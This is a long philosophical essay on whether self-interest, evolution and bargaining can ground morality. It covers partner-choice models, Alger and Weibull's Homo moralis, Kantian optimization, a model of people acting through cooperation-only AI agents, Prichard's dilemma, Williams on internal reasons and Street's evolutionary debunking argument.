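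Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and their colleagues emphasize that people choose their partners. According to *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025), they hold that our moral sense works out the mutual obligations that would benefit partners most. People lose partners to someone more generous if they offer too little, and they also do worse if they accept too little.

A simple version shows how this can produce nearly equal shares. Suppose two people can bake a cake together, and chance decides which of them proposes how to divide it. The other can leave and find a new partner, but loses 5% of a cake by doing so. Each person is the proposer half the time, so each averages half a cake per partnership. Leaving is worth 45% of a cake, so nobody accepts less. If people lost 20% by finding a new partner, they would accept as little as 30%.

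The argument fails if the same people always propose. Suppose yellows always propose and usually offer greens 45%. A green who leaves can expect another 45%, less the 5% she loses by leaving, so she will accept 40%. Once every yellow offers 40%, she will accept 35%, and so on down to nothing. Free choice of partners protects people only if they could as easily have been on the other side of the bargain, or if proposers have to compete for them. It also gives nothing to Carl, whom Gauthier's bargain left out, because he has no contribution to take elsewhere.

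### Someone who could safely take more

Where everyone demands half, even a selfish person should ask for half, because asking for more gets him nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a selfish person does best by cheating someone who cooperates. Chiotis's *Morals by Convention* (2012) uses evolved conventions to repair Gauthier's theory. Through repeated dealings, people develop conventions and learn what to expect from one another, which makes it rational to behave morally without a special disposition to constrain oneself.

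But by the same reasoning, it is rational for a yellow to demand 7 from a green and for the green to accept 3. It is also rational for anyone who knows that his partner will ask for only a third to demand two thirds. The Darwinian veil does not prevent this. Demanding two thirds cannot take over a population because greedy people would keep meeting one another, but a person facing a modest partner is choosing only for himself and knows his own position.

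He may still be reluctant to take more, and evolution might explain why. Torsell's *Egalitarianism and Evolution* (2026) models selfish people and people who dislike inequality, all of whom learn from experience whether to demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5 of 10 units. Under a wide range of assumptions, those who dislike inequality end up with more and replace the selfish. In Torsell's example, they value an outcome at their own share minus a quarter of the difference between the two shares. They would still exploit a partner who asks for 2.5, because taking 7.5 is worth 7.5 − 1.25 = 6.25 to them, while taking 5 is worth 5 − 0.625 = 4.375. A dislike of inequality can therefore spread because it makes people better bargainers, and still leave them willing to take the larger share when it is safe.

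A person who cares more about his partner than this has reason to take only half, whether or not his concern evolved. Selection can also spread much less attractive tendencies. Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, describes a strain of *E. coli* that somewhat lowers its own fitness by making a poison that kills other strains. The strain cannot invade in a well-stirred beaker, but in a petri dish, where bacteria affect mainly their neighbors, a clump of poisoners can take over. Local interaction spreads spite in the dish, as it spread equal shares on the grid. Skyrms therefore says that an evolutionary analysis of the social contract "does not tell you what to do".

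## Homo moralis: when selection favors moral preferences

Skyrms's cake-dividers inherit or copy a demand without evaluating it, whereas real people choose what to do in light of what they want. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari combined choice with selection in what economists call the indirect evolutionary approach. In this approach, people act rationally on their preferences, given what they expect others to do, and the material results of their actions determine which preferences spread. Güth and Kliemt (1998) explain in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach* that evolutionary success depends on people's choices but does not motivate those choices.

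*The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) applies this approach to a small ultimatum game. The proposer divides 2 units and can offer either half or a small amount, such as 0.1. Some people care only about what they receive, so they accept 0.1. Others enjoy revenge enough to reject it. Their enjoyment affects what they choose but brings no material benefit, so it doesn't count toward fitness.

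If people can recognize one another's preferences, as Güth and Yaari assumed, vengefulness spreads for the same reason that a visible temper helps people in Frank's theory. Huck and Oechssler show that it can spread even when nobody can see it, provided that groups are small. Suppose that each member of a group of ten makes a proposal to every other member, and that vengeful people are still so rare that proposers do better by offering 0.1 than by making fair offers. A vengeful member loses 0.9 by rejecting nine of these offers. But because she never has to make a proposal to herself, one more of her own low offers is accepted than of a non-vengeful member's, which earns her 1.9. In groups of more than twenty, she loses more by rejecting offers than she gains from this advantage.

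Selection can favor spite, even when everyone can see each other's preferences. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, describes two people who fish in the same lake, where each person's effort reduces what the other catches. If both maximize their own fitness, each gets 16. If one is visibly spiteful and counts half of the other's payoff as a loss to himself, he fishes harder and the other responds by fishing less. He then gets about 16.02 and the other gets about 14.98, so spite can spread when it is rare. Where one person's effort makes the other's more productive, as in teamwork, visible altruism spreads for the same reason.

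If preferences are private, partners can't respond to them in this way. In a large population that pairs off at random, selection then favors people who maximize their own fitness. Moral preferences seem unable to survive there, because they lead people to make sacrifices that bring them nothing in return.

### The preferences that resist invasion

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull dropped the assumption of random pairing. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2013, kept preferences private but allowed assortative matching. They put almost no limit on what people might want. Let π(*x*, *y*) be the material payoff to someone who does *x* while her partner does *y*. The type that selection favors maximizes

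(1 − *κ*) π(*x*, *y*) + *κ* π(*x*, *x*).

The first part is what she will get, and the second is what she would get if her partner acted as she does. Her degree of morality, *κ*, lies between 0 and 1. She is selfish if *κ* is 0, and if it is 1 she considers only what would happen if everyone acted as she does, which is Alger and Weibull's version of Kant's rule to act only on a maxim one could will to be a universal law. They call anyone with preferences of this form *Homo moralis*, and they prove that the stable value of *κ* equals the degree of assortative matching.

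In the Prisoner's Dilemma, *Homo moralis* values the two acts as follows.

| *κ* | Partner cooperates: cooperate / defect | Partner defects: cooperate / defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 / 4.2 | 0.6 / 1 |
| 0.4 | 3 / 3.4 | 1.2 / 1 |
| 0.6 | 3 / 2.6 | 1.8 / 1 |

With a cooperator, she values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 5(1 − *κ*) + *κ* = 5 − 4*κ*, so she cooperates if *κ* is at least 1/2. With a defector, she values cooperating at 3*κ* and defecting at 1, so she cooperates if *κ* is at least 1/3. She therefore always defects when *κ* is below 1/3 and always cooperates when it is 1/2 or more. In between, she cooperates only with a defector, because she gives up 2 by cooperating with a cooperator and only 1 by cooperating with a defector, while the thought of being copied favors cooperation equally in both cases.

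Alger and Weibull also let people randomize. This changes the thresholds because two people who randomize in the same way will sometimes act differently. With these payoffs, people who can randomize start to cooperate some of the time when *κ* passes 1/4, and always cooperate when it is 2/3 or higher.

To see why these preferences are stable, suppose that everyone in a population does *x* and that a few newcomers do *y*. If *e* is the degree of assortative matching, a newcomer meets another newcomer with probability *e* and an established member otherwise. Newcomers therefore average

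(1 − *e*) π(*y*, *x*) + *e* π(*y*, *y*).

This is what *Homo moralis* maximizes when *κ* equals *e*. If the established members have these preferences, they are already doing the best thing a rare newcomer could do, so no newcomer can do better. Suppose *e* is 0.6 and everyone cooperates, which gives them 3 each. A rare defector gets 5 from cooperators 40% of the time and 1 from other defectors 60% of the time, an average of 2.6. If everyone is selfish instead, they get 1 each, while rare cooperators average 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and spread.

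The proof covers only newcomers who behave differently from the established members. Someone who behaves the same way for another reason does equally well, so selection doesn't remove her. Strictly speaking, the theorem identifies a way of behaving, and *Homo moralis* is one kind of person who behaves that way.

### Who meets whom

Siblings provide the clearest case of assortative matching. Suppose that each child copies the preferences of one parent, chosen at random, and that a new preference is so rare that both parents almost never have it. If Ann has the new preference, one of her parents has it too. Her brother copies that parent half the time, so he has it with probability 1/2. People without the preference almost never have a sibling with it. The degree of assortative matching between siblings is therefore 1/2, the same as their genetic relatedness. *Homo moralis* with a *κ* of 1/2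 is only just willing to cooperate with a cooperative sibling, since she values both acts at 3. According to Alger and Weibull (2016), in *Morality*, the economist Theodore Bergstrom found in 1995 that selection among siblings produces behavior he called "semi-Kantian".

For half-siblings the figure is 1/4. The figure also falls if children sometimes learn their values outside the family. If each child copies a parent with probability 0.8 and otherwise copies a random adult, two full siblings both copy a parent 64% of the time, so their figure is half that, 0.32. With the standard payoffs and pure actions, this is slightly too low for cooperation.

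The same reasoning applies to unrelated people. Suppose schools teach different business values, and graduates form a partnership with a former schoolmate 30% of the time and with a random graduate otherwise. The degree of assortative matching is then 0.3. Because *κ* depends on who meets whom, Alger and Weibull expect the same person to be quite moral within the family and quite selfish in an anonymous market.

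### Acting morally and caring about others

*Homo moralis* differs from an altruist. With a *κ* of 0.6, *Homo moralis* wouldn't cheat a cooperator, as the table shows. An altruist who counts 60% of her partner's payoff alongside her own would, because she values cheating at 5 and cooperating at 3 + 1.8 = 4.8.

A moral person is not always better to deal with than a selfish one, though. Alger and Weibull credit Ariel Rubinstein with an example that can be pictured as two drivers meeting at a narrow bridge. If both push ahead, each gets 0.5. If one gives way, he gets 1 and the other gets 2. If both wait, neither gets anything. Suppose a visitor comes to a country where everybody always pushes ahead. A selfish visitor gives way, because 1 is more than 0.5, and the local driver gets 2. A visitor with a *κ* of 1 does what would be best if both drivers did the same, which is to push ahead at random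 60% of the time. She averages 0.7 and the local driver 1.1, so both do worse than if she had been selfish. This happens because she doesn't take into account that the local driver always pushes ahead.

She need not expect anyone to copy her, however, because *κ* is a preference and not a belief, as Fosgerau and Weibull (2026) stress in *Moral Consumers and the Environment*. They apply the theory to shopping. Suppose that producing a good does 10 units of environmental damage, spread over a large population. A selfish buyer ignores the damage because her own share is negligible. A buyer with a *κ* of 0.3 buys the good only if it is worth at least 3 more to her than its price. If the government taxes the good at 10 and she knows that it returns the money to the public, she buys as a selfish person would. She does so because she cares about what would happen if others did the same, not about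 avoiding guilt over the purchase, and the returned tax now makes up for the damage.

### How moral are people in experiments?

Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) had 136 people play versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game, and estimated each person's *κ* from their choices. They also estimated how much each person disliked having less than their partner, or having more. In *Social preferences or moral concerns*, Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025) reanalyzed the data for 96 of these people. Fitting a single set of preferences to the whole group gives a *κ* of 0.22. The individual estimates average 0.25, with a median of 0.19 and a maximum of 0.89.

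These figures support the idea that many people give some weight to what would happen if others acted likewise. But 0.22 is a modest weight, and someone with that *κ* and no other concern for her partner would defect in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, whether or not she could randomize.

Moral concern doesn't explain why people reject unfair offers either. In Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe's model, *Homo moralis* makes more generous offers as *κ* rises, but accepts any positive offer as long as *κ* is below 1. Only people who dislike getting less than the proposer, which the paper treats as a form of spite, reject positive offers. Moral concern makes them reject more offers, because it reduces the weight they give to the money they would receive. Suppose two people are dividing 10 euros and the responder counts 20% of any gap in the proposer's favor as a loss. She rejects offers below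 about 1.43 euros if she has no moral concern, and below about 2.22 euros if her *κ* is 0.5.

The analysis divides the 96 people into three types. One would give away nearly 40% of a sum of money and reject low offers, another would give away nothing and reject low offers, and the third would give away about 10% and accept anything. All three have a *κ* between 0.19 and 0.26, so they differ mainly in spite. The model is much worse at predicting amounts. It implies that people reject offers below an average of about 3% of the total, whereas an earlier experiment found about 33%. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe therefore treat their predictions as qualitative.

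### What exactly should everyone do?

A Kantian has to decide what it means for others to do the same as she does. The economist John Roemer proposed a test called Kantian optimization, in which she asks whether she would want everyone to scale their contribution up or down by the same factor. If she would, she isn't contributing the right amount. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, show that selfish people can exploit her under one version of this test but not under another.

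Suppose two people each choose how much to contribute. Each unit contributed is worth 1 to each of them, and contributing *x* units costs the contributor *x*²/2. A selfish person contributes 1 unit whatever the other does, so two selfish people get 1.5 each. Two Kantians can contribute 2 units each and get 2 each.

In the first version, a Kantian imagines scaling whole contributions. If her partner is selfish and contributes 1, she settles on about 1.62, the point at which she wouldn't want to scale both contributions up or down. She gets 1.31 and her partner gets 2.12, which is more than Kantians get with each other. Selfish people can therefore invade a population of Kantians who pair off at random.

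In the second version, she scales only what people contribute beyond the selfish amount of 1. A selfish partner contributes nothing beyond that, so scaling doesn't change his contribution. She therefore does what is best for herself given his contribution, which is to contribute 1 as well, and both get 1.5. Two Kantians can still get 2 each. Kantians now do at least as well as selfish people in any mixture, and their type is evolutionarily stable.

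This result depends on two Kantians choosing to contribute 2 each. Contributing 1 each also passes the second test, but then they would gain nothing by being Kantian. The second version also makes the Kantian much like Gauthier's constrained maximizer. A stricter Kantian might say that the first version is correct and that she should put up with the losses. Sloev and Lianos mention a dispute over whether Kantian optimization is rational in itself or relies on motives other than material gain. The first version does seem to need such motives, since following it leaves her with less than the 1.5 she could have had.

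### Agents that can only cooperate

Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, study people who are paired at random and act through AI agents. A "moral" agent can only cooperate, while an unconstrained agent can cooperate or defect. Each person sees which agent their partner has chosen, but not their partner's preferences. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation at 6 in the paper's example, although its material payoff is 3. Conditional cooperators are willing to cooperate if they think their partner will cooperate with probability at least 1/2.

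Suppose that a third of the population are conditional cooperators. Without the moral agent they all defect, because too few others would cooperate. Everyone gets a payoff of 1, so selection favors neither type. Once the moral agent is available, 60% of the conditional cooperators adopt it. Those who keep an unconstrained agent cooperate when they see a moral one, because they can be sure of mutual cooperation. Selfish people keep unconstrained agents and exploit the moral ones. Conditional cooperators now get 1.16 on average, and selfish people get 1.8.

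Both types are better off than before, but selfish people gain more, so conditional cooperators become rarer. When they fall to a sixth of the population, the moral agent is no longer worth using and everyone defects again. If nobody had invented the agent, conditional cooperators would have remained a third of the population.

Making the agents harder to identify reduces the damage. If partners can identify each other's agents only half the time, the decline would stop when conditional cooperators make up a third of the population, so in this example it never begins. An agent that occasionally lets its user defect increases the damage, because it stays worth using for longer. If the constraint fails 10% of the time, conditional cooperators fall to about 15.5% of the population.

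If people can also refuse a partner, one possible equilibrium is for everyone, including the selfish, to use a moral agent and turn away anyone who doesn't. Everyone then gets a payoff of 3, and selection against conditional cooperators stops. But selfish people still do better in other equilibria, and conditional cooperators never have the advantage. Matching is random throughout, so the moral agents are not protected by assortative matching, as *Homo moralis* is, or by reading each other before cooperating, as some programs are.

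### Does surviving make a preference rational?

*Homo moralis* is instrumentally rational because, as Alger and Weibull point out, she consistently maximizes a utility function. But the spiteful fisherman does too, and selection can also favor him.

The literature sometimes confuses survival with rationality. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, sets out to explain why harming someone in return "may be rational" after it is too late to prevent the damage. He shows that people with an incentive to retaliate are more successful. This explains why such people are common, but it gives someone who would rather have the money no reason to retaliate.

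Alger and Weibull's theory gives an egoist less reason to be moral than Gauthier's or Frank's does, because nobody can see whether she is moral and treat her better for it. Suppose that *e* and *κ* are both 0.6, so that everyone cooperates, and that Ann could secretly exchange her preferences for selfish ones. Her partners would be the same people and would still cooperate with her, so she would get 5 instead of 3. Moral people prosper in this model because their partners tend to be moral too, but Ann's being moral doesn't make her partners moral, since she met them for other reasons, such as having gone to the same school.

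In *From Teleology to Evolution*, Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt examine this kind of choice. In one model, people decide in private whether to have a conscience strong enough to make them reward trust. In the only equilibrium where everyone makes the same decision, nobody has a conscience and nobody pays to find out whether others do. The three authors insist that an explanation based on choice is fundamentally different from one based on selection, even when both predict the same behavior.

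Someone who is already *Homo moralis* has a reason to cooperate that doesn't depend on an evolutionary argument, because she wants to act in a way that would turn out well if others did the same. But she may be uneasy about how selection sets the strength of that reason. Kant's rule applies to siblings and strangers alike, whereas selection favors a *κ* of 1/2 between siblings and 0 between people who meet by chance. If she thinks she owes a stranger the same honesty as her brother, she has to defend that belief on other grounds.

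## The undiscovered assault: is self-interest the right reason?

Carlsmith imagines an egoist who is indifferent to other people. One night, for fun, he beats up a homeless man sleeping in an alley and gets away with it. A contractarian can say that the egoist made a mistake, but has to explain the mistake in terms of what the egoist himself stood to lose.

Carlsmith assumes that the social contract protects the homeless man, which is doubtful, since Gauthier's bargain leaves out people with nothing to offer. On that assumption, the homeless man, who cares about his own welfare, would not have accepted terms that let people beat him up for fun. The egoist gains a lot from the agreement as a whole, and others would have kept him out if they had known he would break this rule, so it benefits him to be someone who keeps it. On this account, the assault was a complicated error of prudence, like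 saving too little for retirement.

In this explanation, the homeless man's pain matters only because it would have affected how he bargained. If the egoist were such a good liar that nobody could read his character, he would have had no reason to become trustworthy and made no mistake, though the beating would have hurt just as much. Carlsmith also imagines a system that has no consciousness but "prefers" that nobody take gummy bears into a certain patch of desert. Because people gain by cooperating with it, a constrained maximizer would have the same kind of reason to leave the gummy bears at home as to leave the sleeping man alone.

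The explanation doesn't fit guilt or blame either. A man who felt guilty about an assault would normally be thinking about the person he hurt. If he regretted only the good terms he might have lost because of his character, he would not seem to have understood what he did. People also don't usually blame others for imprudent decisions, even potentially fatal ones such as choosing a homeopath over chemotherapy.

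Carlsmith refers to the philosopher Nicholas Southwood for more on this objection. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of his 2010 book, *Contractualism and the Foundations of Morality*, Southwood thinks that a theory of morality must account for both morality's authority and its concern for others. He concludes that Hobbesian theories, including Gauthier's, don't describe morality accurately. Bocchiola (2015) quotes his complaint that they make the moral point of view "implausibly personal and partial".

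A contractarian can borrow from Frank to explain why guilt concerns the victim, since people have more reason to trust partners who hate hurting others. But this shows only that it is useful to feel that the homeless man matters. If he does matter, he matters even when that feeling is useful to no one.

### Prichard's dilemma

In *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), the Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard described someone who finds his obligations irksome and, like Glaucon, asks for proof that he really ought to meet them. If a philosopher convinces him that keeping his promises will make him happier, he will want to keep them, as a patient wants a medicine once he knows it will cure him. But he still won't know whether he ought to keep them, which is what he asked. Prichard thought even Plato had made this mistake, because Socrates defends justice by trying to show that it benefits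 the just person.

The philosopher could say instead that keeping promises produces something good, but Prichard argued that this is not why people think they have duties. Someone who owes money doesn't infer that he should pay it from the comfort it will bring his creditor. Prichard also argued that if the badness of pain were the reason not to hurt others, it would equally be a reason not to hurt oneself, yet people call wantonly hurting oneself foolish, not wrong. If he was right, even the homeless man's pain does not fully explain why the assault was wrong.

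Prichard thought it doesn't help to call the act itself good, because people who call an act good are praising its motive. If the motive is a sense of duty, the person must already think he has the duty. If the motive is a desire such as kindness, it cannot produce a sense of duty, because someone acting only from kindness is doing what he wants.

Prichard concluded that nobody can derive an obligation from anything else. He thought that someone who knows all the relevant facts about an act recognizes directly whether he ought to do it, just as he recognizes that a three-sided figure must have three angles. He may need more facts first. For example, he might see no reason to give a man a present until he remembers that the man once did him a kindness. But to recognize the duty not to hurt someone's feelings, he needs to know only that they are both human beings in the same world, which is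 also true of him and a stranger asleep in an alley. In *Underivative Duty*, Hurka (2014) notes that other philosophers of the period, from Sidgwick to A. C. Ewing, shared Prichard's most important views, but thinks that Prichard often defended them best.

Copp (2010), in *The Wrong Answer to an Improper Question?*, argues that Prichard confused two questions. In his example, Aurelia is on a crowded bus beside an old man whose wallet is slipping out of his pocket. She might ask whether morality really forbids her to steal it. She might also accept that it does and ask why she should care, since nobody is looking. Even if Prichard is right that nobody can prove to her that stealing the wallet is wrong, it is still proper for her to ask why she should care. The egoist in the alley can likewise admit that the assault was wrong and ask why that should matter.

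Scanlon reformulated Prichard's problem so that it does concern the reason to be moral, and named it "Prichard's dilemma". Rieder (2015), in *How to Solve Prichard's Dilemma*, explains that a good answer has to be both informative and relevant to morality. "Because it's your duty" is uninformative to Aurelia, since she asked why duty should matter to her. "Because you'll be happier" is informative, but Scanlon calls this sort of incentive "implausibly external". Rieder thinks answers can meet these demands to different degrees. Happiness is at least more relevant to morality than the fact that doing right uses more facial muscles.

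Scanlon answers that people have reason to want to live with others on terms that nobody could reasonably reject. He calls this relationship "mutual recognition" and thinks it is worth seeking for its own sake. The relationship consists in acting on such terms, so an assault damages it even if nobody finds out, which is an advantage over arguments from reputation. Rieder objects that the relationship is so close to living morally with others that it explains little. Southwood argues that Scanlon's contractualism is circular because people can reasonably reject a principle only if it is already immoral.

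Scanlon was not trying to convince an amoralist, and his answer would not move Gyges or the egoist in the alley. But it may describe quite well what most people care about when they care about doing right.

### Going through the motions

If Gauthier does convince the egoist, the egoist will leave sleeping men alone but think of this as a nuisance. Prichard said that a man who pays his bills only because he is afraid of the county court does what he ought but not as he ought. The same is true of the reformed egoist, although the homeless man is much better off because the egoist now leaves him alone.

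In a review of Anita Superson's book *The Moral Skeptic*, Suikkanen (2009) explains that Superson distinguishes people who doubt that they have reason to act morally from "motive skeptics", who act morally but lack the motives people admire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Superson's criticism that Gauthier does not answer the motive skeptic. According to the American Philosophical Association (2013), she thinks a complete answer to the moral skeptic must also show that reason requires a moral disposition.

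Superson argues that motive skeptics are divided against themselves, because they recognize reasons that don't move them. They may also have to work to remain unmoved, since people who behave well often acquire good motives by doing so. She uses a Kantian argument against the egoist, who won't even act morally. He thinks his own ability to choose goals gives him reasons, so he is inconsistent if he denies that other people's identical ability gives rise to reasons too.

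Suikkanen replies that the egoist can consistently accept that the homeless man's goals give the homeless man reasons, just as the egoist's own goals give him reasons, without accepting that anyone has reason to serve another person's goals. Suikkanen also finds Superson's answer self-centered, because the only fault it identifies is in the attacker's state of mind. If the egoist's attitudes were coherent, the beating would not be contrary to reason, however much the victim suffered. Replacing self-interest with consistency therefore does not solve the problem that Carlsmith raised about Gauthier.

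### A reason that does not depend on the attacker

Moral realists can say that the homeless man's suffering was itself a categorical reason not to beat him, whatever the egoist wanted. David Enoch defends this kind of realism in his book *Taking Morality Seriously*. Sepielli's review of the same title quotes his belief in "objective, irreducibly normative truths", and Marshall's *Shameless Realism Goes Robust* summarizes his view as holding that morals don't depend on us at all. Unlike the contractarian explanation, the realist one does not change if the egoist is a brilliant liar.

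Scanlon reached a similar view of reasons by thinking about desires. He told Marshall, in *What We Owe Each Other*, that he used to assume most reasons depend on what a person wants. But whenever he examined a case in which a desire seemed to provide a reason, he found the reason came from something about the object, such as that it would be pleasant. He also found that he often wants things he has no reason to pursue. He concluded that desires never provide reasons, except perhaps for breaking ties.

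He does not think that this commits him to mysterious objects. Mathematicians know truths about numbers without coming across numbers in the physical world, and he thinks that people can know truths about reasons by thinking carefully about them. He is as sure as he is of anything that he has a reason not to jump out of the window next to him, because he would die. He says that he and Parfit are "in quite full agreement" about metaethics. (Evolutionary debunkers doubt that people could know such truths, which is a separate problem.)

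The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that people have reasons of this kind at all. In "Internal and External Reasons" (1979), he argued that a person's reasons depend on their "subjective motivational set", which includes loyalties and projects as well as ordinary desires. A person can still be wrong about their reasons. Someone who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. But if a person knows the facts, deliberates well and still finds nothing in their motivations that an act would serve, they have no reason to do it. On this view, as Harrison and Craig (1998) put it in *Internal and external reasons*, the requirements of justice give me a reason only if I happen to want to be just.

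The egoist in the alley seems to be such a person. He knows that the beating hurts, and he reasons well enough to escape the police. Williams would let us call him cruel or selfish, but he objected to the further charge that the egoist is ignoring a reason. That charge seems to mean that the egoist is irrational, and he shows no sign of that.

It is unclear how good Williams's argument is. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, considers it "perplexingly weak" as philosophers usually interpret it, and thinks they have misunderstood it. One common interpretation is that a reason must be able to explain what someone does. A realist can agree, because the homeless man's suffering explains why most people would not hurt him, and it would also explain the egoist's restraint if he responded to it.

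Scanlon thinks Williams was drawn to the idea that people have a reason only if it would be irrational of them not to recognize it. Scanlon rejects this link because he thinks people are irrational when they fail to act on reasons they accept, so someone who doesn't recognize a reason may be mistaken without being irrational. This is a good reply, but it has a drawback. If Scanlon is right, the egoist had a reason to leave the man alone, but there may be no argument from the egoist's own beliefs that would make him recognize it.

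Williams's view is awkward for contractarians too, because he said the same about prudence. On his view, someone who cares only about tonight has no reason to care about the cooperation he will miss next year. Gauthier's answer to the egoist therefore also depends on a motive that a person might lack, though very few do.

Parfit argued the opposite in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will happen on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. If this man has a reason not to choose the agony, then some reasons don't depend on what people now want, and a stranger's suffering might also give people such a reason. A defender of Williams could answer that the man will mind the agony when Tuesday comes, whereas the egoist will never mind the homeless man's pain.

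Some philosophers still hope to show that a person's most basic desires can be open to rational criticism. Michael Smith gave one account of how in *The Moral Problem*. Thirty years later, in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, he says this account was wrong and looks for a better one in the nature of agency. If he succeeds, the egoist's indifference might be irrational after all.

### Gauthier's liberal individual

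In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier described a "liberal individual" who joins cooperative arrangements because they benefit her, then comes to care about the other participants and to value fair dealing for its own sake. He didn't expect people to spend their lives calculating. Musicians in an orchestra, for example, gain something none of them could have alone, and they naturally become fond of the people they play with. Carlsmith suggests that caring may also be less work, because someone who constantly has to consider what others want may find it easier to give weight to their wishes than to keep working out how those wishes affect her own interests.

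A liberal individual would feel guilty about a person she hurt. Self-interest explains why entering the arrangement was sensible for her, but, as in a friendship, she doesn't have to think about her own interest afterward. This greatly weakens the objection that self-interest is the wrong motive.

Appealing to feelings that grow out of cooperation doesn't help with the egoist in the alley, who has never developed them. The feelings also may not extend to a homeless man with whom nobody cooperates. If they do, the reason a person who has them leaves him alone no longer depends on her own advantage, as with the cook who cares about his partner.

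McClennen instead defended self-interest as the only epistemologically respectable starting point for justifying moral principles. An egoist already accepts it, which was also the attraction of Gauthier's original argument. But Scanlon points out that "people have reason to do what satisfies their desires" is itself a claim about what people have reason to do. If such claims are suspect, this one is too. Treating a reason as merely a fact about what would satisfy someone would avoid the problem, but Scanlon thinks judgments about reasons would then lose their force.

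McClennen also admitted that most attempts to base morality on rational choice achieve less than their proponents claim. He thought the solution was to rethink rationality in terms of genuinely cooperative activity. That may be right, but an egoist has no more reason to accept this new conception of rationality than to accept Gauthier's later one.

Carlsmith once thought the wrong-reason objection was more or less decisive, but he has since softened. He is sympathetic to subjectivism, the view that people's reasons depend on what they care about. Subjectivists usually say that morality is a matter of caring about people like the homeless man, so they have to admit that someone who doesn't care has no such reason to leave him alone. Gauthier can approve of caring and still offer an argument to people who don't care. An argument meant to persuade someone who wants only paperclips has to appeal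 to that desire, so it is a little unfair to object that it does.

Carlsmith also thinks that morality often feels as it would to Gauthier's agents, like a burden similar to taxes. But he doubts that what Gauthier describes is morality, and he suggests calling it "cooperation" instead. That seems right. Gauthier gives some egoists a reason not to attack people, which is worth having, but his defenders should concede that this reason is not what makes the attack wrong. Realists explain much better what was wrong in the alley, but they have to concede that the egoist could understand it completely, reason without error and go on hitting the man.

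## Darwin's hive bees: evolution against moral realism

Realists believe that the assault in the alley was wrong whatever the egoist wanted, but natural selection helped to shape the minds that hold this belief. Darwin saw that selection could have produced very different moral beliefs. In *The Descent of Man* (1871) he wrote that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", as worker bees seem to. Mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

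Darwin thought that such people would still have a conscience, because on his theory any social animal with enough intelligence would acquire one. Its social instincts lead it to enjoy the company of its group and to help them, and its memory lets it recall times when it ignored those instincts. Hunger is strong but soon passes, while the social instincts are always there, so an animal that ate while a companion needed help would feel dissatisfied afterward. Language lets the group make its opinion known, and habit strengthens the social instincts. An intelligent bee would acquire a conscience in the same way, and it might trouble her if she spared her brother.

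Vlerick, in *Better than Our Nature?*, quotes Darwin's contemporary Frances Cobbe, who thought his theory dealt "a deadly blow at ethics" because it reduced the moral sense to a "provincial prejudice". The bee example does not prove this by itself, since the bees could simply be wrong about killing their brothers. But they would be as sure that the killing is a duty as humans are that it is murder, and selection would have produced both convictions in much the same way. A realist has to explain why humans, rather than the bees, would be right.

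### Street's dilemma

In 2006 the philosophers Sharon Street and Richard Joyce each published an influential evolutionary debunking argument. Both arguments start from the idea that selection would have produced people's moral beliefs whether or not those beliefs were true. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues against realism about all evaluative claims, including non-moral ones such as claims about what people have reason to do for their own sake.

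Street first argues that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. In many cultures, people think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay those who treat them well. She asks why people don't hold the opposite values, for example that someone's kindness is a reason to harm him. She answers that creatures with such values would have run off cliffs and attacked their offspring, and so left few descendants.

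Animals can inherit simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, as a bird feels a pull to feed its young, and Street thinks that human moral judgments grew out of such tendencies. She does not claim that people inherit moral beliefs themselves. Whether someone accepts that "one ought to help those who help you" probably depends mostly on culture and upbringing. But if humans had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, people would probably have come to quite different conclusions about infanticide.

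Realists then have to say how this influence is related to the independent truths they believe in. If it is unrelated, Street compares the situation to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which might get there, but only by luck. Since people could have valued an enormous range of things, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had led them to value the right ones.

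Selection might instead have favored people who could recognize evaluative truths. Parfit suggested something like this when he compared our ability to respond to reasons with the cheetah's speed and the giraffe's neck. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with another, which she calls the adaptive link account. On this account, judging that one should return a favor works rather like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. The judgment links a situation to a response that helped our ancestors reproduce, and it would have helped them just as much if it had been false.

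The adaptive link account is simpler because it does not rely on evaluative truths. It also makes the evolutionary benefit clear. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, but it is hard to see what harm would come to one that failed to notice an independent moral truth. The account also explains beliefs that many people now reject, such as the belief that outsiders matter less than members of one's own group. People who favored their own group tended to help relatives and those likely to return the help. A realist who thinks this belief is false cannot say it spread because it was true.

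Street's argument as it applies to morality can be set out as follows:

1. If moral realism is true, moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes.
2. Natural selection has thoroughly influenced people's moral judgments.
3. Selection either favored judgments because they were true or influenced them in a way unrelated to their truth.
4. If its influence was unrelated to their truth, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if most of them were true.
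5. The hypothesis that selection favored them because they were true is a worse explanation than the adaptive link account.
6. So if moral realism is true, people's moral judgments are probably mostly false.

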